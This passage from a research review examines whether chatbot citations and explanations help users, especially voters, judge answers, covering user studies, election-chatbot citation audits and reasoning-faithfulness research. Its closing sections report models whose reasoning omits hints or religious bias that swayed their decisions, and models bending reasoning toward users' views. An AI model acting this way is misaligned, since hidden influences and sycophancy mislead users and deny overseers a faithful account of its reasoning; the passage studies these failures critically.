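| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5% | 53.8% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points | 52.6% | 48.2% |
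| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points | 51.5% | 49.0% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about six points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten, as we would expect if people were learning from the sources. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

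The result is encouraging, but users still judged answers poorly. Even with sources, they accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers and made correct decisions only slightly more often than they would have by guessing. This was partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. That is why people who saw only the answer did worse than chance.

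Adding an explanation to the sources removed much of their benefit on wrong answers, but it also led people to accept more right ones. If the acceptance rates in the table stayed the same, sources with an explanation would lead to more correct decisions than sources alone whenever the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time. The threshold rises to about 73% if accepting a wrong answer does twice as much harm as rejecting a right one. Many chatbots would pass both thresholds on simple factual questions, so designers have a weaker case for giving sources without explanations than it might first appear from the experiment.

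Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. For example, one contained the claim that Brazil had more than two thirds of South America's population, followed by figures of 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with a consistent one. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so something else about those questions may have affected the result. Still, some people seem to read closely enough to do the arithmetic.

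### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Ding and colleagues found that citations raised trust whether or not they were relevant, while Kim and colleagues found that sources made people more discerning. These findings conflict less than they seem to.

One reason is that the studies used different sources. Kim and colleagues used real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate, so when Theta was wrong, its sources usually contained the information needed to correct it. Many of Ding and colleagues' citations were unrelated to the question. Kim and colleagues also displayed full web addresses below the answer, which are more inviting than a number in brackets.

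The studies' choice of measures matters at least as much. Ding and colleagues did not record whether GPT-4's answers were right, so they could not have detected any improvement in judgement. Kim and colleagues also asked for ratings, and the results were similar to Ding's. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised participants' rating of how well Theta justified the answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. It also raised their confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 47.1%.

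Sources made Theta's answers look better justified both when it was right and when it was wrong, though ratings rose more when it was right. In the same experiment, sources also led fewer people to accept the wrong answers. A researcher who had collected only the ratings would have concluded that sources were misleading people.

Participants' comments suggest that they used sources in both of the ways described at the start. Forty-five people wrote that they went against Theta when its answer conflicted with its sources. Twenty-nine said they went against it because there were no sources, which means they judged the answer only by whether it had any.

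### How often people open a source

In the main experiment, participants clicked on at least one source in 25.8% of the responses that included sources. More than half of the participants (189 of 308) never clicked on one, while 45 clicked every time they could. Participants in the think-aloud study had checked sources in 63.8% of cases, but a researcher was listening, which probably made them more diligent.

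Participants who clicked on a source made better decisions, but they chose whether to click, so clicking may not explain the difference. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click and 19.5% for those who had no sources. Those who clicked were therefore still wrong 63% of the time. Over the whole experiment, participants opened a source and avoided Theta's error in about 57 of the 616 cases where Theta gave a wrong answer with sources.

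A designer might hope to do better by changing where the sources appear. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, tested this with policy questions. They asked 372 Americans to write a short essay with help from a chatbot on universal health care, regulating social media misinformation or editing the genes of human embryos, eggs and sperm. Each participant had one of four layouts:

- a collapsible list of sources, which the user had to unfold
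- a card that appeared when the user moved the mouse over a citation
- a list of sources at the end of each answer
- a sidebar that kept each source next to the text citing it

| Layout | Times a user opened a source | Total reading time | Sources cited in essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 4.5 | 69 seconds | 5.4 |
| Hover card | 1.2 | 23 seconds | 5.4 |
| List at the end | 2.2 | 41 seconds | 5.5 |
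| Sidebar | 2.6 | 52 seconds | 5.5 |

These are averages for a whole session, in which the chatbot showed about 26 citations. Users opened sources almost four times as often with the collapsible list as with hover cards. This difference may reflect what each layout displayed without a click more than it reflects users' curiosity. The cards showed a source's title, website and a short extract, so someone who found enough there had less reason to open the page.

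The last column shows a more worrying result. Participants had to cite at least four sources, and in every group they cited more on average than they opened. Those with hover cards cited more than four sources for every one they opened, so most of their citations must have rested on an extract or only on the chatbot's account of the page. People who ask a chatbot for references may therefore pass them on without having read them.

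Layout had no significant effect on trust, confidence or how transparent people found the chatbot. He and Liu also scored the essays for critical thinking with an automated system. Essays by sidebar users scored lower than those by collapsible-list users when the chatbot gave few citations, and higher when it gave many. The rounded coefficients imply equal scores at about 18 citations. But the number of citations depended partly on how long people talked to the chatbot, so more engaged users may have seen more citations.

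The sidebar might still be the best layout for comparing many sources on a disputed policy. He and Liu's experiment can't show whether the sidebar helps users catch mistakes, because the essays had no right answer and the researchers did not plant any errors.

### Checking somewhere else

People who ignore a chatbot's links may be checking its answers in another way. To find out, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) used a browser extension to record which pages participants visited. The 199 people in the final sample answered six multiple-choice questions. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones, always with working links, and a button next to the chatbot opened a Google search. Participants could also use any other website or chatbot, and they earned £0.10 for each correct answer.

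About 28% of participants opened no outside page during the whole task, and between 36% and 38% opened none on any given question. Most people therefore did check, but they hardly ever used the chatbot's own links, which accounted for 1% of visits to pages other than AI tools. Based on the average number of visits, that is roughly 20 clicks across 1,194 answers.

This fits the habits people reported to Warren and colleagues. The search button made it unusually easy to look elsewhere, so the share of visits through the chatbot's links might be higher in other settings. Even so, using citation clicks to measure how much people check could miss nearly all of their checking.

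The rates in these studies differ so much partly because the researchers counted different things.

| Study | What counted as checking | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Kim and colleagues, think-aloud study | Checking sources in ChatGPT's responses | 63.8% of cases with sources |
| Kim and colleagues, experiment | Clicking on at least one of three sources | 25.8% of responses with sources |
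| He and Liu | Opening a source to read it | 1.2 to 4.5 times per session, with about 26 citations |
| Yazan and colleagues | Opening one of the chatbot's links | Roughly 20 visits for 1,194 answers |
| Yazan and colleagues | Opening any outside page | 62% to 64% of answers |

Checking elsewhere did not clearly help. Participants who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. Those who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they did no better than usual on questions where they consulted more of these tools, so they may have been more capable users to begin with.

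The choice of questions helps explain this, because Yazan and colleagues deliberately picked ones on which sources conflict. One asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The researchers counted Colombia as correct, but the chatbot answered Venezuela, which Wikipedia's article on the subject ranked higher. A careful participant could have checked the chatbot's answer against Wikipedia and become more confident in the wrong answer.

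The participants may also have been unusual. Most people who read the survey's introduction dropped out, which the researchers blame mainly on the extension. Those who stayed knew that the extension was recording their visits, and some may have used a separate browser window to avoid it.

### Which answers people check

People don't seem to open citations mainly when an answer is wrong, though citations would be more useful if they did. In Yazan and colleagues' study, the chatbot's correctness had no detectable effect on whether participants visited an outside page. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when answers came without an explanation, people clicked on sources for 28.2% of right answers and 27.9% of wrong ones. With an explanation, they clicked for 25.0% of right answers and 22.1% of wrong ones.

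Users who check answers can't already tell which ones are wrong, so most of their checking goes to answers that were right. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and a user checks a quarter of its answers at random, the user will check about 19 right answers for every wrong one and leave about three quarters of the wrong answers unchecked.

Differences between people did predict checking. In Yazan and colleagues' study, 82 participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none for any of them. People who trusted chatbots more in general were much less likely to look elsewhere. This also supports the view that the doubters in Ding and colleagues' experiment were the ones who checked, though Yazan and colleagues measured trust only after the task.

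Half of the participants had a chatbot that used emojis and called each question "amazing". They agreed with its wrong answers more often than the other participants did, but were about as likely to look for other sources.

### Political questions

Participants in Ding and colleagues' study trusted answers to political questions 0.31 points more than other answers. Citations raised trust by only slightly more, though the estimate for political questions is imprecise. The researchers think people phrased political questions in ways that fitted what they already believed, and so got answers they liked. But the study did not measure whether answers agreed with participants' politics, so this explanation is a guess.

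It is a guess that users trust an answer more simply because it agrees with their politics, but if they do, the consequences for voting advice are serious. Citations may then help least with the claims that most need checking, because voters have little reason to open the source for a claim they welcome. Citations could also persuade voters to take an unwelcome claim seriously. Testing these possibilities would require an experiment that varies both the citations and the political direction of the answer, and Ding and colleagues varied only the citations.

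The researchers found no sign that people checked political answers more often than other answers. Liberals checked more than conservatives, men more than women, and people in cities more than people elsewhere, but the researchers hesitate to read much into these differences because the sample was small.

Familiarity with a subject may not help people reject a wrong answer either. In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants who felt more familiar with a question's topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer. None of the questions was about party politics, and most participants felt unfamiliar with all of the topics. But if the result carries over to politics, voters who follow it closely could be easier to mislead than they expect.

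### When a citation improves judgement

The best evidence that citations improve judgement comes from an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which took place under favourable conditions. Each question had a definite answer, the sources were few and mostly accurate, and a single page could correct many of the mistakes. Some voting questions are like this. For example, a voter can check whether a candidate supported a particular bill by opening the official record of the vote.

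Citations are much less likely to help when the cited page contains the same mistake as the answer, as Wikipedia did on plant biodiversity. Such pages are common in politics. If a chatbot misdescribes a ballot measure because it drew on the opposing campaign's website, and it cites that website, a voter who opens the link will find the same description and become more confident in it. To catch the mistake, the voter would need a source that did not depend on the campaign, such as the text of the measure. So how often chatbots' citations are accurate and balanced matters as much as whether anyone opens them.

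If people don't open the links, citations probably make them accept more of whatever the chatbot says, like the hypothetical user in the first section. Kim and colleagues did find that people who were given sources but didn't open them rejected slightly more wrong answers than people who were given none. But people chose whether to click, so existing differences between those who clicked and those who didn't could easily explain this result.

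Voters can't check everything, and the evidence suggests that a feeling of doubt is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. Before filling in a ballot, they would probably do better to open the sources for the one or two claims that would change their decision if false.

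## Can users rely on the sources that chatbots cite?

Opening a citation helps only if the page behind it is sound. Four faults can make a citation misleading, and they look alike to someone who sees only a link:

- The page does not exist.
- The page exists but does not support the claim.
- The page supports the claim but comes from a partisan or careless publisher.
- Each page is sound, but together the pages leave out one side.

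A voter can click a citation to see whether the page exists, and read the page to see whether it supports the claim. To spot a partisan publisher, the voter usually has to do another search to find out who runs the site. A missing side of the debate is the hardest fault to notice, because the voter has to look for something the answer doesn't contain.

### Scoring the citations in one answer

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures:

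Citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ all statements that need support

Citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Every statement about the outside world needs support, even if it seems obvious. A citation that supports only part of a statement still counts towards precision if no single citation fully supports the statement but its citations together do.

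Suppose a voter asks about Measure K, a fictional sales tax, and gets an answer of four sentences that cites five pages.

| Statement | Pages cited | What the pages contain | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure K would raise the sales tax by half a cent. | A, B | A is the text of the measure and gives this rate; B is about parking fees | Yes |
| It would raise $40 million a year for road repairs. | C, D | C gives only the amount; D gives only the purpose | Yes, by C and D together |
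| The mayor opposes it. | E | E reports that the mayor has taken no position | No |
| Similar taxes have not hurt shops in nearby cities. | None | – | No |

Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five cited pages (A, C and D) count as supporting citations, so precision is 60%.

An invented link would lower precision just as page B does. But neither score would change if page C were a leaflet from the campaign for Measure K. An answer could score 100% on both while taking all its information from that campaign's website. The scores also don't measure whether a claim is true. The answer gives no source for its claim that shops in nearby cities are doing well, but the claim may still be true.

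### Links that do not open

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten AI systems, most of them since replaced by newer models. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of the links did not open. The researchers looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Between 3% and 13% of all links had no archived copy and probably never existed. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the archive is incomplete, so this test can show only that a link is likely to be invented.

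Links about elections can also stop working for political reasons. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, whose team asked chatbots about election conspiracy theories. One in three responses contained broken links or misleading citations. Norden said that many of the broken links led to federal government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. Voters who click on these links can't easily tell them from links that the chatbot made up.

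Missing pages are probably the easiest fault to fix, because software can test a link before the user sees it. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for this, the share of links confirmed dead fell below 1% for each, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visitors or required payment.

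### Pages that do not support the claim

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected the AI summaries that Google showed for trending searches in March and April 2026. They used a language model to split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the cited pages. They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support. No cited page mentioned the claim for 7.0% of all claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%.

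Political summaries did better, with about 6% of claims unsupported. But Google showed a summary for only 7.5% of political searches, compared with 13.7% of all searches, so the 6% figure comes from just 162 answers, all to searches Google chose to summarize. The true rates may also be lower, because the researchers' software did not read social media pages. If those pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the answers that cited them, the overall rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

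Other systems had done much worse a few months earlier. In August 2025, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured citation precision of 31% to 79% across six systems, most of them "deep research" tools that run many searches and write a long report. An AI judge assessed the citations, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators.

Xu and colleagues also found that the quality of a source was barely related to whether it supported the claim it was cited for. Sending chatbots to better websites would therefore not stop them from misreporting what those websites contain.

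### Who tests chatbots on elections

Several organisations tested chatbots before the 2026 midterms. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published in Politico in September. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* presents a larger test of news and politics, while States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers practical questions about voting. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked similar questions in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that has studied attempts to manipulate chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes an experiment that NPR ran with NewsGuard.

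These tests defined failure in very different ways, and most of the organisations have some stake in the results.

| Test | Answers | Who judged them | What counted as a failure | What the organisation sells or wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 168 from seven chatbots | Its own analysts | Citing a partisan site styled as local news, especially without identifying it as partisan | Sells ratings of news sites |
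| Forum AI | 12,542 from four chatbots | AI judges adjusted to match a bipartisan panel of experts | A factual error, a partisan lean or a poor choice of source | Wants its proprietary evaluations to become trusted infrastructure |
| States United | 402 from ChatGPT and Google, in the main round | Its own researchers, using official election sites | A false claim; also an incomplete answer or no mention of the state's election site | Wants AI companies to send voters to official sites |
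| De la Fuente and colleagues | 2,400 from six models | Analysts and a language model | An incomplete, outdated or false answer, or a failure to refute a false claim | Wants independent evaluation of AI models |
| NPR | 180 from six chatbots | NPR, using NewsGuard's fact-checks | Failing to reject a false story clearly | A news organisation, but its partner sells ratings |

### Partisan sites that look like local news

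In NewsGuard's audit, 48.2% of the answers (81 of 168) cited at least one partisan site styled as local news. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

Two of the sites covered Alaska's Senate race. The Alaska Independent sounds like a local newspaper, and its name is similar to that of the Juneau Independent, which reported that an organisation called American Independent Media was behind the site. One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind The Alaska Navigator. A chatbot could name either site accurately without telling voters who was behind it, which is what they most needed to know.

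The share of answers that cited a partisan site ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. These percentages imply only 24 answers per chatbot, of which 7 cited a partisan site for Grok and 17 for ChatGPT. Of the 81 answers that cited partisan sites, 61 cited only left-leaning ones and 20 cited only right-leaning ones. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, which fits Yamil Velez's concern that chatbots favour whoever publishes the most.

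NewsGuard used prompts involving twelve partisan sites, so its audit shows what can happen where such sites are active, but not how often chatbots cite one when answering an ordinary election question. But when De la Fuente and colleagues asked how to register, vote by mail or prove one's identity, government sites made up 60% of the citations and civic nonprofits about 25%, and no model tended to cite partisan sources.

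Both results can be right, because election offices publish voting rules but don't compare candidates. A chatbot asked whom to support has to draw on news sites, campaigns and advocacy groups, so voters are most likely to get partisan sources when they ask for political advice.

### Good sources do not guarantee right answers

States United found factual errors in 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, and none in early 2026. This is progress, but the second round used different questions and covered fewer states. At least 79 of its 402 answers were only lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong.

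Many of the accurate answers omitted information voters needed. ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates for 88.9% of questions about governors' races and mentioned the state's election site in only 39.4% of all its answers.

De la Fuente and colleagues tested harder cases in June 2026, asking more detailed questions about ten states chosen partly because their rules had recently changed. In English, 12% of answers about voting were outdated or false, and another 16% were incomplete or unclear. For example, Arizona voters whose ballot signature didn't match the one on file had five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini gave an older deadline of five business days, which could have made a voter two days late.

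Old pages that remain on official sites can contribute to such errors, and the researchers urge election offices to look for these pages. The mix of sources had no clear relationship with accuracy. Government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's, yet these were the two most accurate models. Answers without citations did badly, though, and only about a third were complete.

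Forum AI's results also show that chatbots with better sources do not always give more accurate answers. Claude had the highest average score for source quality, but 41% of its answers contained a factual error. ChatGPT's error rate was 9%, even though 51% of its answers on foreign policy cited at least one foreign state-controlled outlet.

### Are chatbots wrong 90% of the time?

Forum AI reports that 90% of chatbot answers about the midterms failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* turned this into a headline that the tools are "wrong 90% of the time". Its author discloses being one of Forum AI's experts.

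Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. Another 54% or so failed only because of bias or sourcing, which are more open to dispute than factual errors.

An answer is also more likely to fail when it must pass three tests. Forum AI's AI judges agreed with its experts 86% of the time. If the judges wrongly failed flawless answers 14% of the time on each test, and these mistakes were independent, they would fail about 36% of flawless answers overall (1 − 0.86³). The true figure could be much lower, since in some of the disagreements the judges may have passed answers that the experts failed.

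Some of the sources were clearly poor choices. When asked about liberals' views on gun regulation, Claude and Grok both cited Ammo.com, an online firearm retailer. Other suspicious sources may have done little harm. When asked what form of government the United States has, Claude cited Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, which is a strange choice but doesn't make the answer wrong.

### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

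NPR's experiment had more favourable results. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. For each story, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

An answer counted as a debunk only if it rejected the story at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots did this about three quarters of the time.

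When NPR compared chatbots with search engines, it counted only complete failures to challenge a false story. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

This standard was lenient to both search engines and chatbots. A search page could pass with a single good link, which the user would still have to find and open, and a chatbot could pass with a muddled answer, such as a Meta AI answer that presented a false story as reported news and included doubts only in the sixth paragraph. Google fairly objected that such questions are rare, but they are also the ones where a bad answer would mislead people most.

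The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search results linked to them. The chatbots may have done better than the search results because they sometimes assessed a source instead of just linking to it. ChatGPT, for example, warned that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition appeared to come from Chinese state media.

The result may not carry over to local politics. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more mistakes when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful. De la Fuente and colleagues saw a similar pattern. In English, the six models refuted 91% of false or misleading claims about elections, but five failed to refute one about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. A misleading account of a city council candidate's record may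 have no fact-check for a chatbot to find.

### Sources that are missing

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* analysed the links in 12,600 responses from six chatbots. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The researchers attribute these differences to licensing and to rules on copying websites. A user who sees no links to the BBC can't tell whether its articles were irrelevant or the chatbot had no access to them.

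Conservatives complain about a different omission. Fox News reported that three chatbots largely ignored a controversy over old Reddit posts when asked for the latest major developments about the Democratic politician Graham Platner. One question proves little, but *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models and found that the news sources leaned clearly to the left. Few of them were of low quality.

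Yang measured an outlet's leaning by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared its articles more on Twitter. The result therefore describes the outlets' audiences and doesn't show that their reporting was slanted. But conservatives will often find that a chatbot has left out the outlets other conservatives read.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked six systems 168 debate questions and called an answer one-sided if it lacked either arguments for or arguments against. Depending on the system, between 55% and 95% of answers were one-sided. But the questions were often leading, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and someone who asks for reasons on one side can expect to get them. Still, a voter who asks why Measure K is a bad idea may get an accurate answer with perfect citations and never see the case for it.

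### Reliability labels for outlets

A label beside a citation could save voters a second search to learn about the publisher. NewsGuard announced in May 2026 that its reliability ratings now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini answers. Users have to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, because OpenAI and Google have not built the ratings into their chatbots.

Both Xu and Yang used scores that merge several sets of ratings from experts and the public, including NewsGuard's, into one number for each of 11,520 websites. The method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of ratings that captures the most variation between sites. The scores run from 0 to 1, with Reuters at 1.000, The New York Times at 0.859 and Facebook at 0.407.

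Combined ratings still depend on the raters' judgements about what makes an outlet reliable, so a voter who distrusts the raters has no reason to trust their average. These judgements can be contestable. States United's "Mixed and Unreliable" category, for example, includes Turning Point USA, a conservative organisation, along with all of YouTube and Reddit, so an election official's own YouTube video would count as a poor source.

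A study's findings can also depend on which credibility rating it uses. Xu and colleagues found that Google's AI summaries cited more credible sites than the first page of search results did. The finding held under two alternative ratings, but a third showed no significant difference.

Defenders of labels can reply that the ratings agree more often than not, and that without them a voter can judge a site like The Alaska Navigator only by its name. Labels could also avoid much of the dispute by stating who owns or funds a site instead of scoring its reliability. People of any party can check whether One Nation is behind The Alaska Navigator. NewsGuard's audit supports this kind of label more than a score, because the chatbots left out the sites' political ties.

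Either kind of label would be hard to keep current as new sites appear. The Alaska Independent registered its web address on May 30, 2026, five months before the election. In Xu and colleagues' study, the combined scores covered only 60% of the links in Google's summaries. A label also can't show users whether a reputable page supports the claim it is cited for.

### Do voters react to the outlets cited?

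Voters might trust a chatbot less when it cites outlets associated with the other party. Yang looked for a related effect in 1,534 cases where users chose between two answers that both cited news. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the outlets was significantly associated with which answer users preferred.

This doesn't show that partisans ignore the outlets. Yang's analysis did not separate users by party, so left-leaning users could have favoured left-leaning outlets and right-leaning users right-leaning ones, cancelling each other out. The comparisons also covered all kinds of subjects, and many users may not have looked at the sources.

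A better test would show Democrats and Republicans the same true and false claims and vary only the outlet cited. It could also measure whether a partisan label leads voters to reject true claims from the other side's outlets as well as false ones.

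## Does showing the model's reasoning help?

Citations can support the facts in a recommendation, but they can't show how a chatbot got from those facts to its advice. A chatbot can explain that step in four ways. Suppose it advises a voter to support Measure K, the fictional sales tax for road repairs.

| Account | When the model writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Before the answer | "The user rents and drives to work. Sales taxes take a bigger share of a low income. But the roads are bad. Wait, must the city spend the money on roads? The text says so. Lean yes." |
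| Reasoning summary | After the trace | "Compared the cost of the tax with the benefit of better roads, and checked how the city must spend the money." |
| Post-hoc explanation | After the answer | "Half a cent is a small price for $40 million of road repairs a year." |
| Two-sided explanation | After the answer | "For: the money must go to road repairs. Against: the tax takes a bigger share of a poor household's income." |

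A two-sided explanation gives arguments both for and against the answer. In this example, the burden on people with low incomes appears in the trace and the two-sided explanation, but not in the summary or the post-hoc explanation. The summary contains nothing false, but a voter who cares about poverty would learn much less from it.

### What stated reasoning leaves out

Even a full reasoning trace may be unfaithful, because the model generates the text and can leave out whatever decided its answer. Researchers often test for this by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a line saying that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B and its reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning has left out something that influenced the answer.

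Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this kind of test in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. When an expert's opinion had swayed these models, they mentioned it 53.9% of the time, compared with 35.5% for a supposed earlier answer.

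These rates depend a good deal on what researchers count as a mention. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The questions also came from academic and science tests, so none of these figures measures how often a chatbot's reasoning about a candidate is faithful.

Which text the user can see also matters. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning trace and the visible answer separately for words related to a hint, in 10,506 cases where the model had given the wrong answer the hint suggested.

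| Where the words appeared | All six kinds of hint | A professor's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% | 58.8% |
| Trace only | 55.4% | 38.7% |
| Answer only | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Neither | 11.8% | 2.4% |

Readers would have found a mention of the hint in about a third of cases if they read only the answers, and in 88% if they also read the reasoning traces.

The 88% figure probably overstates how often the traces reveal a hint's influence. Young's keywords included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in a long trace for other reasons, and a trace can mention a professor without revealing that the professor's opinion determined the answer. Some of the models might also have given the same wrong answer without a hint. But the difference between traces and answers is large, which is awkward for companies that replace the trace with a summary. Young did not test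 whether summaries keep these mentions.

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for hidden influences in more ordinary decisions. They gave seven models pairs of job, loan or university applications that differed in one detail. In one pair of loan applications, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in one response, but said in the other that good credit outweighed the same ratio.

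Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where its decision changed between versions of an application, it cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. Some of those changes were probably chance, since the researchers took one response to each version and counted changes in both directions. The overall difference in approvals is better evidence that religion influenced Claude's decisions than any single change, and nobody could find that difference by reading one response.

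### Reasoning that agrees with the user

Voters often tell a chatbot what they already think, and this can affect its reasoning as well as its answer. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions with and without a suggested answer. Some of the questions had no correct answer, including everyday moral dilemmas and items from a survey of social attitudes.

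The six models, all now old, followed the suggestion more often on these subjective questions than on factual ones, and more often when it came from an authority than from the user. They usually followed it less often when asked to reason step by step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one exception. On factual questions it had first answered correctly, it adopted the user's suggested wrong answer 17% of the time with reasoning and 8% without.

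Feng and colleagues also looked inside three of the models as they reasoned. When a model moved towards the suggested view on a subjective question, its argument tended to become one-sided and ignore trade-offs, but the argument's length, grammar and emotional tone hardly changed. A voter who says they are leaning towards Measure K might therefore get a fluent argument for it that omits the burden on poorer households, and be unable to tell from the style that anything is missing.

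*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. Models that handle images as well as text gave in to the user at nearly the same rate in their reasoning as in their answers. The average gap was 1.39 percentage points after one message and 0.77 points under repeated pressure. The study counts this agreement as faithfulness, but reasoning that builds a case for the user's mistaken view and then endorses it would pass this test even if it never mentioned the user's influence. The result is therefore much better evidence that the reasoning matches the answer than that it discloses what caused the answer.

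### Do explanations help people spot wrong answers?

An unfaithful explanation could still be useful if it helped people notice mistakes. Palod and colleagues tested this with high school graduates, with 25 people in each of five conditions. Each person judged DeepSeek R1's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, earning $0.25 for each correct judgement. Half of the answers were wrong, and most participants could not solve the problems themselves.

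Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw the full trace, a summary of it by GPT-4o-mini, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote both kinds of explanation after R1 had answered, so neither recorded how R1 solved the problem.

| Shown with the answer | Precision | Recall | Correct judgements | False trust rate |
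|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 55.4% | 64.6% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 59.1% | 67.7% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that participants accepted. Because there were as many wrong answers as right ones, these two columns are enough to work out how often people accepted a wrong answer:

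Wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60.9 of every 100 right answers. Those made up 53.3% of everything they accepted, so they accepted about 114 answers in total (60.9 ÷ 0.533), of which about 53 were wrong. The same calculation works for every row.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (derived) | Gap | Wrong answers accepted (as published) |
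|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 points | 54.2% |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points | 54.0% |
| Summary | 65% | 52% | 13 points | 51.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 17 points | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 46.9% |

The last column comes from a separate table in the paper, whose figures differ slightly from those in the first.

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing participants the trace raised their acceptance of right answers by 15 points. Their acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 2 points on the derived figures and didn't rise on the published ones. Participants who saw the trace distinguished right from wrong answers about as well as those who saw a two-sided explanation, and made the same share of correct judgements. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that traces, like one-sided explanations, are "persuasive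 but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a trace only persuaded people, acceptance of right and wrong answers would have risen by similar amounts.

The paper also states that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing only the answer, but its own table lists a lower false trust rate for both. The criticism fits one-sided explanations better than traces, since one-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 points. However, they also raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points.

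### Checking the significance tests

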